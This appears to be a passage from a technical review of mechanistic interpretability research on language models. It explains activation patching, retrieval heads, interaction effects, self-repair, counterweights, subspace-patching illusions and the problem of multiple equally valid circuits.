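The list of heads also depends on the score. Bayram compared the simple score with a stricter one, based on attention from the answer's tokens to the needle. The two lists shared only 22 per cent of their combined heads in Qwen2.5-7B and 47 per cent in OLMo-2.

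Lin and colleagues found that the active heads also vary from one generated token to the next. They applied the scoring rule separately at each step in Llama-3.1-8B. On average, 13 heads were copying at any one step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at some step. Of the heads that copied at either of two consecutive steps, 28 per cent copied at both. The scoring rule may cause some of this turnover, because a small shift in attention can move a head's largest weight to another token and change its score from 1 to 0.

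At each step, they then ran the model once to see which heads were copying, discarded the token, and reran the step with those heads masked. This damaged retrieval much more than masking the same number of heads, on average, from the usual fixed list. When they masked up to 20 of the active heads, several heads from the fixed list began copying in their place, but accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0.

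Lin and colleagues conclude that the heads active at a given step are irreplaceable. However, the comparison favours those heads, because the first run shows which ones attend to the token that the model is about to write. A head from the fixed list may be attending elsewhere at that step, in which case masking it does not worsen the output.

A more practical test used five heads to select the relevant parts of the context for questions that require several facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing new heads at each step gave an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 0.559, compared with 0.510 for a fixed list. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed list did better.

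Variengien and Winsor likewise found that in Pythia-2.8b, the heads that supplied the answer differed from prompt to prompt but were in the same range of layers. So a statement such as "the model fetches the answer after layer 16" can be true across prompts even if no single head is involved in all of them.

### Worked examples in a 70-billion-parameter model

In some prompts, the context shows the model what kind of answer to give without containing the answer itself. Xu, Zhang and colleagues studied this in Llama-3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026). Each prompt gave up to 48 descriptions with their matching words, then a new description for which the model had to supply the word. For example, the answer to "Earth's natural satellite" was "moon".

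They first looked for a subspace, a limited set of directions in the residual stream, whose internal structure stayed nearly constant from the middle to the late layers. Then they corrupted part of the prompt and restored only the component of the last-position vector that lay in this subspace. The table shows the peak recovery with 24 examples, as a share of the log-probability that the correct word lost because of the corruption.

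| What the researchers corrupted | Peak recovery | Layer of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the examples | 91% | About 40 |
| Words in the examples | 88% | About 40 |
| The new description | 98% | About 42 |

Patching random subspaces of the same size recovered much less. Recovery from patching the subspace declined in later layers and dropped sharply at the end, unlike recovery from patching the whole vector. So by then, the information that determines the answer was no longer confined to the subspace.

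Xu and colleagues also patched individual attention heads. When the examples were corrupted, the heads that mattered were mostly in layers 17 to 40, and those before layer 38 attended mainly to the examples. When the new description was corrupted, the important heads were in layers 33 to 42, with a separate group in layers 79 and 80 that attended almost entirely to the arrow at the end of the prompt. They suggest that this separate group turns a finished result into a particular token.

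Removing the subspace from the vector lowered the right word's log-probability by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, around 44 to 45 and 77 to 78. This means the word's probability fell to less than 37 per cent of its former value. The model still kept part of its ability, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of redundant routes.

### Directions that the output map barely reads

Information can also be carried by directions that hardly affect the logits. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) examined the 5 per cent of directions that least affect the unembedding matrix's output, 205 of 4,096 in the models tested. The logit lens barely detects information in these directions, so a ranking such as ARC-JSD's, which favoured heads in the higher layers, could miss components that write to them.

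The researchers intervened on four layers at a time, shuffling the weakly read components among the token positions within each prompt. They left the rest of each vector and the whole first token unchanged. They tested the model on NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, two benchmarks in which a passage contradicts a known fact, and on three sets of yes–no questions without a passage. The table shows how often the model gave the target answer a higher probability per token than the alternative. For NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, the target is the passage's answer.

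| Model and questions | No shuffling | Layers 16–19 | Layers 20–23 | Layers 24–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B, stored facts | 0.95–1.00 | 0.92–0.99 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NQ-Swap | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ConflictQA | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
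| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, stored facts | 0.95–1.00 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 |

As a control, Kuleshova and colleagues shuffled a larger set of ordinary directions, chosen to do the same damage to predictions on general text as shuffling the weakly read ones. In layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B, this lowered the scores on stored facts to between 0.80 and 0.83 but left NQ-Swap at 0.81. This counts against the explanation that the questions about stored facts were harder to disrupt because they were short and needed only a yes or a no. The weakly read directions therefore matter more for using the passage, and the ordinary ones more for stored facts.

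Shuffling the weakly read directions raised the probability of the model's stored answer only slightly more than that of wrong names found in neither the passage nor the model's memory. The shuffling therefore seems to disrupt the model's access to the passage rather than its choice between the passage's answer and the stored one.

The effect also extended well beyond the layers in the table. In another test, models had to continue a random 64-token string that had already appeared once. Swapping the weakly read components between strings brought Qwen3-8B's copying close to zero for every group of layers that began between layers 4 and 20. A peak at layers 20 to 23 on one benchmark is therefore not evidence that only these layers use the subspace.

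### Comparing the layers

The layers identified in these studies range from the first quarter of a network to the last layer. A toy model shows how the results can all be correct. Suppose that in layer 3, a 12-layer model brings the subject of the question to the last position, and in layer 5 it brings the instruction about which source to use. In layer 8, it copies the city's name from the context if the instruction calls for it. The experimenter patches the whole last-position vector after one layer, using a different prompt pair each time.

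| What differs between the prompts | After layer 2 | After layer 4 | After layer 6 | After layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The instruction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The city named in the context | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each number is the fraction of the effect recovered. Three experimenters who each tested a different prompt pair would report that the model "uses the context" at layers 3, 5 and 8, respectively.

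Sorting the published results by step similarly removes much of their spread. The last column gives each layer number as a fraction of the model's total number of layers.

| Step | Study and model | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the task from examples | Xu and colleagues, Llama-3.1 70B | 17–40 | 21–50% |
| Reading the request | Variengien and Winsor, Pythia-2.8b | By 15 | 47% |
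| Reading the request | Variengien and Winsor, Llama 2 70B | 39–43 | 49–54% |
| Reading the new description | Xu and colleagues, Llama-3.1 70B | 33–42 | 41–53% |
| Choosing between sources | Minder and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 12–16 | 38–50% |
| Fetching the context's answer | Variengien and Winsor, Pythia-2.8b | 16–27 | 50–84% |
| Fetching the context's answer | Minder and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | From 24 | From 75% |
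| Writing the token | Xu and colleagues, Llama-3.1 70B | 79–80 | 99–100% |

In all of these models, the request and the choice of source reach the last position by about the middle of the network, and the answer reaches it in later layers. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy at looking up a dictionary entry jumped at layer 19 of 32, and this layer also belongs to the fetching step. The retrieval heads, which receive a score only while the model is copying, belong to that step too.

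The layer at which an intervention finds an effect depends on the token position as well as the step being studied. Cheng and Zhang found that information about a task transferred best at layer 8 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, earlier than the peaks at half depth in Llama-3.1 70B. But they patched the tokens of the worked examples, where the information starts out, while Xu and colleagues patched the last position, where it arrives. Meng and colleagues traced stored facts to MLPs at the subject's name, about a third of the way through GPT-2 XL. The search by Minder and colleagues could not have detected such MLPs. The layers it identified, 13 to 18, are where attention brings the stored answer to the last token.

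Two of the studies report results by layer for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and these are harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues found that the model fetches the context's answer at layer 24, but in the other study, shuffling the weakly read directions did the most damage in layers 16 to 19 and the least in layers 24 to 27. The two results are compatible if the shuffling interferes with what layer 24 needs to read. Damage in the earlier layers would spoil the passage's tokens, or the signal about which source to use, before layer 24 fetches the answer, while damage from layer 24 onwards would mostly come too late. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and Minder and colleagues had fine-tuned their copy of the model.

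Some differences between tasks and models remain even when the step, the position and the method are the same. In most of the models that Variengien and Winsor studied, the request arrived at earlier layers for completing patterns in random strings than for answering questions. In Llama 2 70B, it arrived in the same narrow band of layers for every task. Falcon 40B did not show this pattern, and Variengien and Winsor could not tell whether Llama 2 70B's size or its architecture was responsible for it.

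## Whether a patching score measures a component's own contribution

In the toy models with two copying heads, each head's patching score measured that head's own contribution, because the two contributions are additive. In real models, contributions are often not additive, and researchers disagree about what a patching score measures in those cases.

Suppose again that replacing "London" with "Rome" lowers the London-minus-Paris logit difference from +3 to −2, a total effect of 5. Suppose also that two heads carry the city's name to the last position. The table compares a model in which either head alone is enough with one in which both are necessary.

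| London minus Paris (logits) | Either head is enough | Both heads are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | +3 | +3 |
| Corrupted run | −2 | −2 |
| Corrupted run, one head patched to its clean value | +3 | −2 |
| Clean run, one head patched to its corrupted value | +3 | −2 |
| Denoising score of each head | 5 | 0 |
| Noising score of each head | 0 | 5 |
| Interaction | −5 | +5 |

The last row shows how much a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model:

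interaction = *Y*(clean run) − *Y*(clean run, *c* corrupted) − *Y*(corrupted run, *c* clean) + *Y*(corrupted run)

This is the noising score minus the denoising score. It is negative if component *c* matters less when the rest of the model has its clean activations, and positive if it matters more. It is zero in toy model 3.

When either head is enough, the two denoising scores sum to 10, twice the total effect, and the two noising scores sum to 0. When both heads are necessary, the denoising scores sum to 0 and the noising scores sum to 10. Averaging the two directions gives each head 2.5 in both models, so the averages add up to the total effect but don't distinguish the two models. ContextCite's weights had the same problem distinguishing two copies of a fact from two halves of one.

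The dictionary lookup that Zeng and colleagues studied in Qwen3.5-9B resembles the first case, because later layers could replace the lookup in layer 19. Noising alone would have given that lookup a score near zero.

### Interactions in GPT-2

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that an interaction can enter the noising score of any component in a transformer. The residual stream carries information past every component. When an experimenter patches a head, the rest of the stream still reflects the original prompt, and the later layers process the two together. If the output measure is a smooth function of the residual stream, then

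interaction = *δ*ᵀ*Hβ*

where *δ* is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, *β* is the change in everything that reaches the same point by other routes, and *H* is the average curvature of the output measure. The interaction is therefore zero if the later layers are linear, and it tends to be small if the two prompts are nearly alike.

The researchers ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by each score. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. Their other main test was indirect object identification, the task of completing the John-and-Mary sentences. In this task, some heads detect the repeated name, and their signal helps direct the name movers to the other name.

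On this task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it contained three different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three different names was only 0.15. Low correlations can be partly due to how the many heads that hardly matter are ranked, so the results for heads with known functions are better evidence. Those results come from 1,000 prompt pairs for GPT-2 small, with three different names in the corrupted prompt.

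| Heads | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest name mover | 1 | 12 |
| Four backup name movers | 4–12 | 15–128 |
| Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name | 19–139 | 2–26 |

The strongest name mover had a denoising score of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, which left a noising score of 0.294. The detecting heads instead score higher under noising than under denoising. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads does little while the heads it works with remain corrupted. A researcher who kept the 26 highest-scoring heads would miss most of the backup heads if they ranked by noising score, and nearly all of the detecting heads if they ranked by denoising score.

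Choosing more similar prompts could make the interactions smaller. But with swapped names, both prompts contain a repeated name, and all four induction heads are among the nine that the noising ranking places outside the top 26. One of these heads had ranked second with three different names.

Interactions also make single scores a poor guide to the effect of patching several components together. For two components *A* and *B*,

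effect of noising both = noising score of *A* + noising score of *B* + cross-interaction

The cross-interaction measures how much one head's noising score changes once the other head is already corrupted. In the two-head example, it is +5 when either head is enough, because corrupting each head alone scores 0 but corrupting both scores 5 (5 = 0 + 0 + 5). It is −5 when both heads are necessary, because corrupting either head alone already scores 5 and corrupting both still scores 5 (5 = 5 + 5 − 5).

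Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a large cross-interaction between the 26 heads of the known circuit and the other 118. Ablating the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. Whether those 118 heads help with the task therefore depends on whether the circuit is intact.

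A head's interaction does not show which other component is responsible for it. All four backup heads in the table had negative interactions, but for three of them, ablating the name movers changed the noising score by at most 0.02, so their negative interactions are not evidence that they stand in for the name movers. Another head had an interaction of only −0.07, but its noising score rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the same ablation, and only this joint ablation showed that it was a backup.

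Some benchmarks would not reveal these problems. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers with weights compiled from a program, so they know the correct circuit. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component they patched.

### Self-repair

The strongest name mover scores so low by noising partly because other heads can make up for its loss. In this effect, called self-repair, a behaviour partly survives an ablation because later components' contributions change. Wang and colleagues saw it in GPT-2 small, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues later found it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023).

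One study used 1,209 factual prompts to measure the importance of each layer in a model in two ways. The first was the layer's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The second was how much that logit fell when the researchers replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct effect, because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

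In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 add more to the answer's logit. This compensation is called the hydra effect. MLPs in late layers, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, also compensated by lowering it less after the ablation.

The compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. A layer's direct effect and the compensation for its loss were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92 per cent of the variance. Nearly all the compensation for that layer's loss came from MLPs.

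Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that can work without them.

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and prompts about facts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads while several models read ordinary text. They measured

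self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. The rescaling before the unembedding matrix may have caused 30 per cent of the self-repair. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final vector, and the rescaling then enlarges what remains. This can make it look as if other components compensated for a head in the last layer, even when no head or MLP comes after it.

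Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to small sets of MLP neurons that opposed a head's output, and did so less when the head was removed. The neurons differed between prompts. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Counterweights and graded ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later components already oppose a signal before anyone ablates its source, and that this opposition disappears when the signal does, which looks like a repair.

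Suppose a head adds 5 logits on the clean prompt and none on the corrupted one, and a later neuron always subtracts 0.6 times what the head adds. On the clean prompt, the neuron subtracts 3, so the net effect is 2. Ablating the head removes both its 5 logits and the neuron's −3, so the output falls by only 2. Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of 3, although the neuron has followed the same rule throughout.

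A single ablation compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish this neuron from one that switches on only after damage. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps. They gave four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, pairs of statements that differed in one detail, which made one true and the other false. The model had to say which was true.

In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers call these the core. If a core neuron has activation *a* on one statement and *a′* on its partner, they set it to

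*m* + ½*λ*(*a* − *a′*)

where *m* is the average of *a* and *a′*, and *λ* is the dose. At *λ* = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at 0 it has the midpoint, which does not distinguish the two statements, and at −1 it has its partner's value.

Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses, but the experimenter does not choose them. If the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, well beyond the value for the false statement. Replacing the activation with an average over many prompts gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose for a particular pair can be far from 0. Replacing it with the activation from a random prompt gives a random dose, which could account for some of the token-to-token variation that Rushing and Nanda observed.

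At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later components contributed to the verdict. They replaced a component's activation with its value from a run on the partner statement and recorded how far the model's preference for the right verdict fell. In that run, they set the core the same distance from the midpoint, but on the other side. At a dose of 0, the core was therefore the same in both runs, so any remaining contribution came from information that had bypassed it.

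They propose a linear law:

contribution at dose *λ* = *b* + *γλ*

A component with a negative slope *γ* is called a counterweight because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, while one with a positive slope is called a relay because it passes the signal on. In Gemma-2-9B, one counterweight's contribution rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal.

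The tests covered 81 directions in the four models, mostly the outputs of single neurons, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the other 13 had slopes near zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

A component that suddenly switched on would also produce a nonzero slope, so the slope alone does not show that the response is a straight line. To test this, the researchers fitted the lines using only the doses 1, 0 and −1, then ran the model at ½ and −½. The lines predicted the new contributions with a median error of 9 per cent of each direction's range, and explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch between those doses, but another smooth curve might fit just as well, because the new doses lay between the old ones. Beyond a dose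 of −1, the response levelled off and the lines no longer fitted.

The study also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation it checked, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. The slope tended to be steeper when the model's weights showed a closer match between what the core writes to the residual stream and what a later component reads from it, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The same match predicted the component's contribution in the unaltered model about as well, so the relationship is not specific to compensation.

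These results come from a task with a true-or-false answer at a single token. The researchers also selected directions whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be different elsewhere. They also tested the law on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed it, all of them counterweights. Nobody has shown that the attention layers in the Chinchilla model, or the heads that copy a fact from a document, work this way.

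Counterweights also cannot explain every low noising score. In the example with the neuron that subtracts 0.6 times the head's output, denoising the head restores 2 logits and noising it removes 2, so the interaction is zero even though the head itself adds 5. In GPT-2, the strongest name mover scored 2.575 under denoising and 0.294 under noising, a difference that a linear counterweight cannot produce. Some other part of the model must respond nonlinearly, at least when the prompts differ as much as those Vaidyanathan and colleagues used.

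A head's patching score can differ from the direct effect of its output for two reasons. First, later components may cancel part of that output. If they cancel a fixed proportion, patching in either direction measures the net effect, which is what remains after the cancellation. The net effect is the right measure for predicting how removing the head changes the answer, while the direct effect is the right measure for describing the head's output. Second, the head's effect may depend on the state of the other components, in which case even the net effect has no single value.

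### Patching one direction inside a component

Patching a smaller part of a component does not necessarily avoid these problems. Minder and colleagues switched a model between the context and its stored knowledge by changing the residual stream along one trained direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a patch of this kind can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

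They illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and returns its input unchanged:

hidden units = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 · *h₁* + 2 · *h₂* + 1 · *h₃* = *x*

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output, but it is dormant, meaning it stays at zero for every input. Only the third unit carries information from the input to the output.

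Suppose we run the network on the input 1 and patch in the activation from the input 5, but only along the direction that points equally towards *h₁* and *h₂*. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. A successful patch of *h₃* would produce the same output, but here *h₃* has not changed. The two inputs differ in the disconnected unit *h₁*, and patching along this direction uses that difference to activate the dormant unit *h₂*, which changes the output.

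The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small, again on indirect object identification. The MLP in layer 8 comes between the heads that signal the position of the repeated name and the name movers that respond to the signal, but it plays no significant part in the task. The researchers trained one direction in this MLP's neuron activations and another in the residual stream after the layer, each to reverse the position signal. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the patched model favours the wrong name on average.

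| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

The disconnected part of the MLP is what its output matrix maps to zero. For the residual stream, the researchers used the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching the entire MLP had a slight effect in the opposite direction. The residual-stream direction passed both checks.

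Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and still found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original. Finding such a direction is therefore little evidence of what the MLP has learned. They expect these directions to exist in many MLPs that lie between two communicating components. The MLP might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel, but they consider this less likely because the cancellation would have to be almost exact.

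In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method, which several of them had developed. They object to the word "illusion" and argue that a real signal can also lie partly in a disconnected direction, because nothing in training prevents it. Removing that part could make a correct explanation fail the test.

Their example uses the same three-unit network. After they remove the disconnected part of *h₃*, the patch gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5 because they leave the remaining direction shorter than unit length. This makes the test seem to reject the one unit that produces the output. A patch along a direction normally uses a unit vector, and with one the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5, because the network has only one output and removing the disconnected part leaves the same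 direction in both cases. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test separates real signals from misleading ones.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues found that patching the MLP direction reversed GPT-2's choice of name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the residual-stream direction. Wu and colleagues obtained nearly the same results, about 4 and 70 per cent, and interpret the low figure as meaning that the search found nothing. By that measure, the MLP direction would not have been mistaken for the real one. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a task, so a component would look important if patching it consistently removed almost half of the logit difference, even if patching it alone rarely changed the answer.

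They also reported misleading directions for stored facts in GPT-2 XL, such as one that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may simply return the other prompt's answer, and that a proper test would train on many examples and evaluate on new ones.

The two groups agree that the search can find real signals. Makelov and colleagues recommend running it on the residual stream, because everything at that position has to pass through it, and checking more than the final output. Minder and colleagues did both, finding their direction in the residual stream at the last token and showing that written instructions moved the activations along it in ordinary runs. Activations would also move along the misleading direction in the three-unit network, since the disconnected unit varies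 with the input. A further test would be whether later components normally read the direction.

### How to check a score

Patching in both directions is the check that requires the least compute, with one more run per component and prompt pair. The difference between the two scores is the interaction. If it is close to zero, the component's effect does not depend much on the rest of the model for that pair of prompts. If the scores differ, reporting both is more informative than choosing one or averaging them.

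Suppose that denoising either of two heads in a real model restores "London", but noising either one alone changes nothing. The next step is to noise both. If the answer then changes to "Rome", the heads are alternatives, as Heimersheim and Nanda would expect from the first result. If the answer still doesn't change, a third route carries the name, and the experimenter has to noise a larger group of heads together, as was necessary for Bayram's retrieval heads.

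A graded patch replaces a component's activation with a mixture of its clean and corrupted values:

(1 − *k*) · (clean value) + *k* · (corrupted value)

Patching in mixtures at *k* = 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1 shows whether the output changes in proportion to the signal or jumps at some point. To see whether later components offset the change, the experimenter also has to measure them at each step. The mixtures stay between values that the model produces on real prompts, whereas setting an activation to zero may take it far outside that range.

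Controls can rule out other explanations for a large effect. Patching in an activation from an unrelated prompt shows how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone. For a trained direction, the experimenter can also patch the whole component, and can repeat the patch along the direction with its disconnected part removed. Testing on prompts with different cities and wording shows whether the result applies beyond the examples used to find it.

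*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, counts the evidence for a circuit as strong if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it and the effect carries over to new examples. A head with a backup would fail the ablation test even if the model normally relies on it, so failing that test is a reason to ablate the head together with others before ruling it out.

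Testing every combination of heads is possible only for a short list. Ten heads form 45 pairs and 1,023 groups, while the 26 heads of the GPT-2 circuit form 325 pairs and about 67 million groups. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by ablating the name movers as a group, which they could do because they already knew what those heads did.

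## Whether there is a single location to find

The view that there is often no single location depends on the difference between measuring a component's effect and showing that the mechanism is located there. When an experimenter patches one head in the "Rome" run and the answer changes to "London", the size of that change is a definite fact about the model, because the experimenter has fixed the prompts, the component and the output measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that this indirect effect is identifiable, but argues that the experiment does not identify the head as the site of the mechanism, because another part of the network might be able to produce the same answer.

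The paper traces the problem to overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Unlike the limits of output measures, this problem can remain even when an experimenter knows exactly what each part of the network does, because there may still be no reason to call any one part the location.

### Two heads and three circuits

An appendix to the paper works through the smallest possible case where either of two heads is enough. Heads A and B each carry a city's name to the last position. The model answers "London" if at least one head carries "London", and "Rome" otherwise. On ordinary prompts, both heads carry the city the context names.

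A common way to test a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and check whether the model's answers stay the same. In this model, switching a head off has the same effect as making it carry "Rome". Head A alone, head B alone and the pair together all pass the test. Only the empty circuit fails, because it answers "Rome" to every prompt. Testing more prompts of the same kind would not distinguish between the three circuits that pass.

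Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves heads A and B tied. Their roles are identical, so any other rule that treats them alike will also tie them.

Patching a single head can help researchers choose between circuits that otherwise fit equally well. If a circuit omits head A, then patching A in the full model should change nothing, and the experimenter can test this.

| Run | Full model | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
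|---|---|---|---|---|
| "London" prompt | London | London | London | London |
| "Rome" prompt | Rome | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| "Rome" prompt, A patched to "London" | London | London | Rome | London |
| "London" prompt, A patched to "Rome" | London | Rome | London | London |

Denoising head A rules out the circuit with only B, and noising head A rules out the circuit with only A. The experiment therefore has a unique answer, which is the pair of heads. No further experiment could show that "London" came from one head rather than the other, because both supplied it and nothing else distinguishes them.

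The tie was easy to break because the network had only two pathways and the experimenter knew both. In a large network, two pathways may be redundant on some prompts but not others, so nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves this as an open problem.

### Exhaustive search in small networks

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to test every circuit. One had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit as its own network, and 85 gave the right answer every time. The circuits could overlap, so they are not necessarily 85 separate routes.

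They then worked out which logic gates the neurons in each circuit could be computing. On average, about 536 different interpretations fitted each circuit.

They also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could implement its steps. They tested each match by swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms for XOR, and both had perfect matches in the same network, 159 in total.

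Swapping activations distinguished between the two heads but did not single out one explanation here. One difference is that these swaps test a match only on the neurons it includes, while the tests in the table above also cover a head the circuits leave out. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for every component and justify any omissions.

As the networks' hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so the two trends would have opposite effects on the number of interpretations.

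One larger network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which had three neurons each, contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced its answers. Combining any of these with all of the earlier layers gives a circuit for the entire network, so the entire network has at least that many.

### Alternative circuits in pretrained models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but after finding one, researchers can search for another. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for the John-and-Mary sentences in GPT-2. They trained a mask to select connections that could do the task with all other connections set to zero, then trained a second mask with an added penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

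Both circuits chose the right name every time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96 of them, or 4.1 per cent of the combined set. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. As the researchers repeated the search until they had 20 circuits, the number of connections shared by all of them kept falling. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and they could still find other good circuits after ruling out any one of the three.

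Chen and colleagues distinguish this from self-repair. They argue that these circuits coexist when the model runs normally, rather than taking over only after an ablation.

One of their own measurements makes this less certain. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about what guessing between two names would give, yet the remaining network contained all but 96 of the second circuit's connections. Either those 96 shared connections are essential to the second circuit, or that circuit works only when the rest of the network is removed. The experiment shows that GPT-2 contains two nearly separate sets of connections that can each do the task in isolation, but not whether the intact model uses both.

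Alternatives are also more common on some prompts than others. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba.

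Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons. In some cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it.

| Model | Questions on which all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions with two disjoint sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
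| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Disjoint subsets were more common when the right answer had a smaller lead. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which it led by less than 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 on which it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and calls the pattern exploratory, but it is plausible because a smaller lead takes fewer neurons to overturn. The search covered only the 12 selected neurons, so a question without disjoint subsets may still have alternative subsets elsewhere in the network.

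### Seventy-five copying circuits

Circuits that look different may still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a task that the model could solve only by copying from the prompt. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the target word.

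Five sets of prompts posed the same task with different words. Four sets differed in how frequent their words were in the training data, and the fifth mixed the frequencies. For each set, the researchers extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 75 circuits in all. They used ACDC, a procedure that tests connections one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes the output distribution.

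Overdetermination makes this procedure sensitive to small differences, such as the order in which it tests the heads. In the two-head model, if it tested head A first, removing A would change nothing, so the procedure would discard A and then have to keep B. If it tested B first, it would keep A instead.

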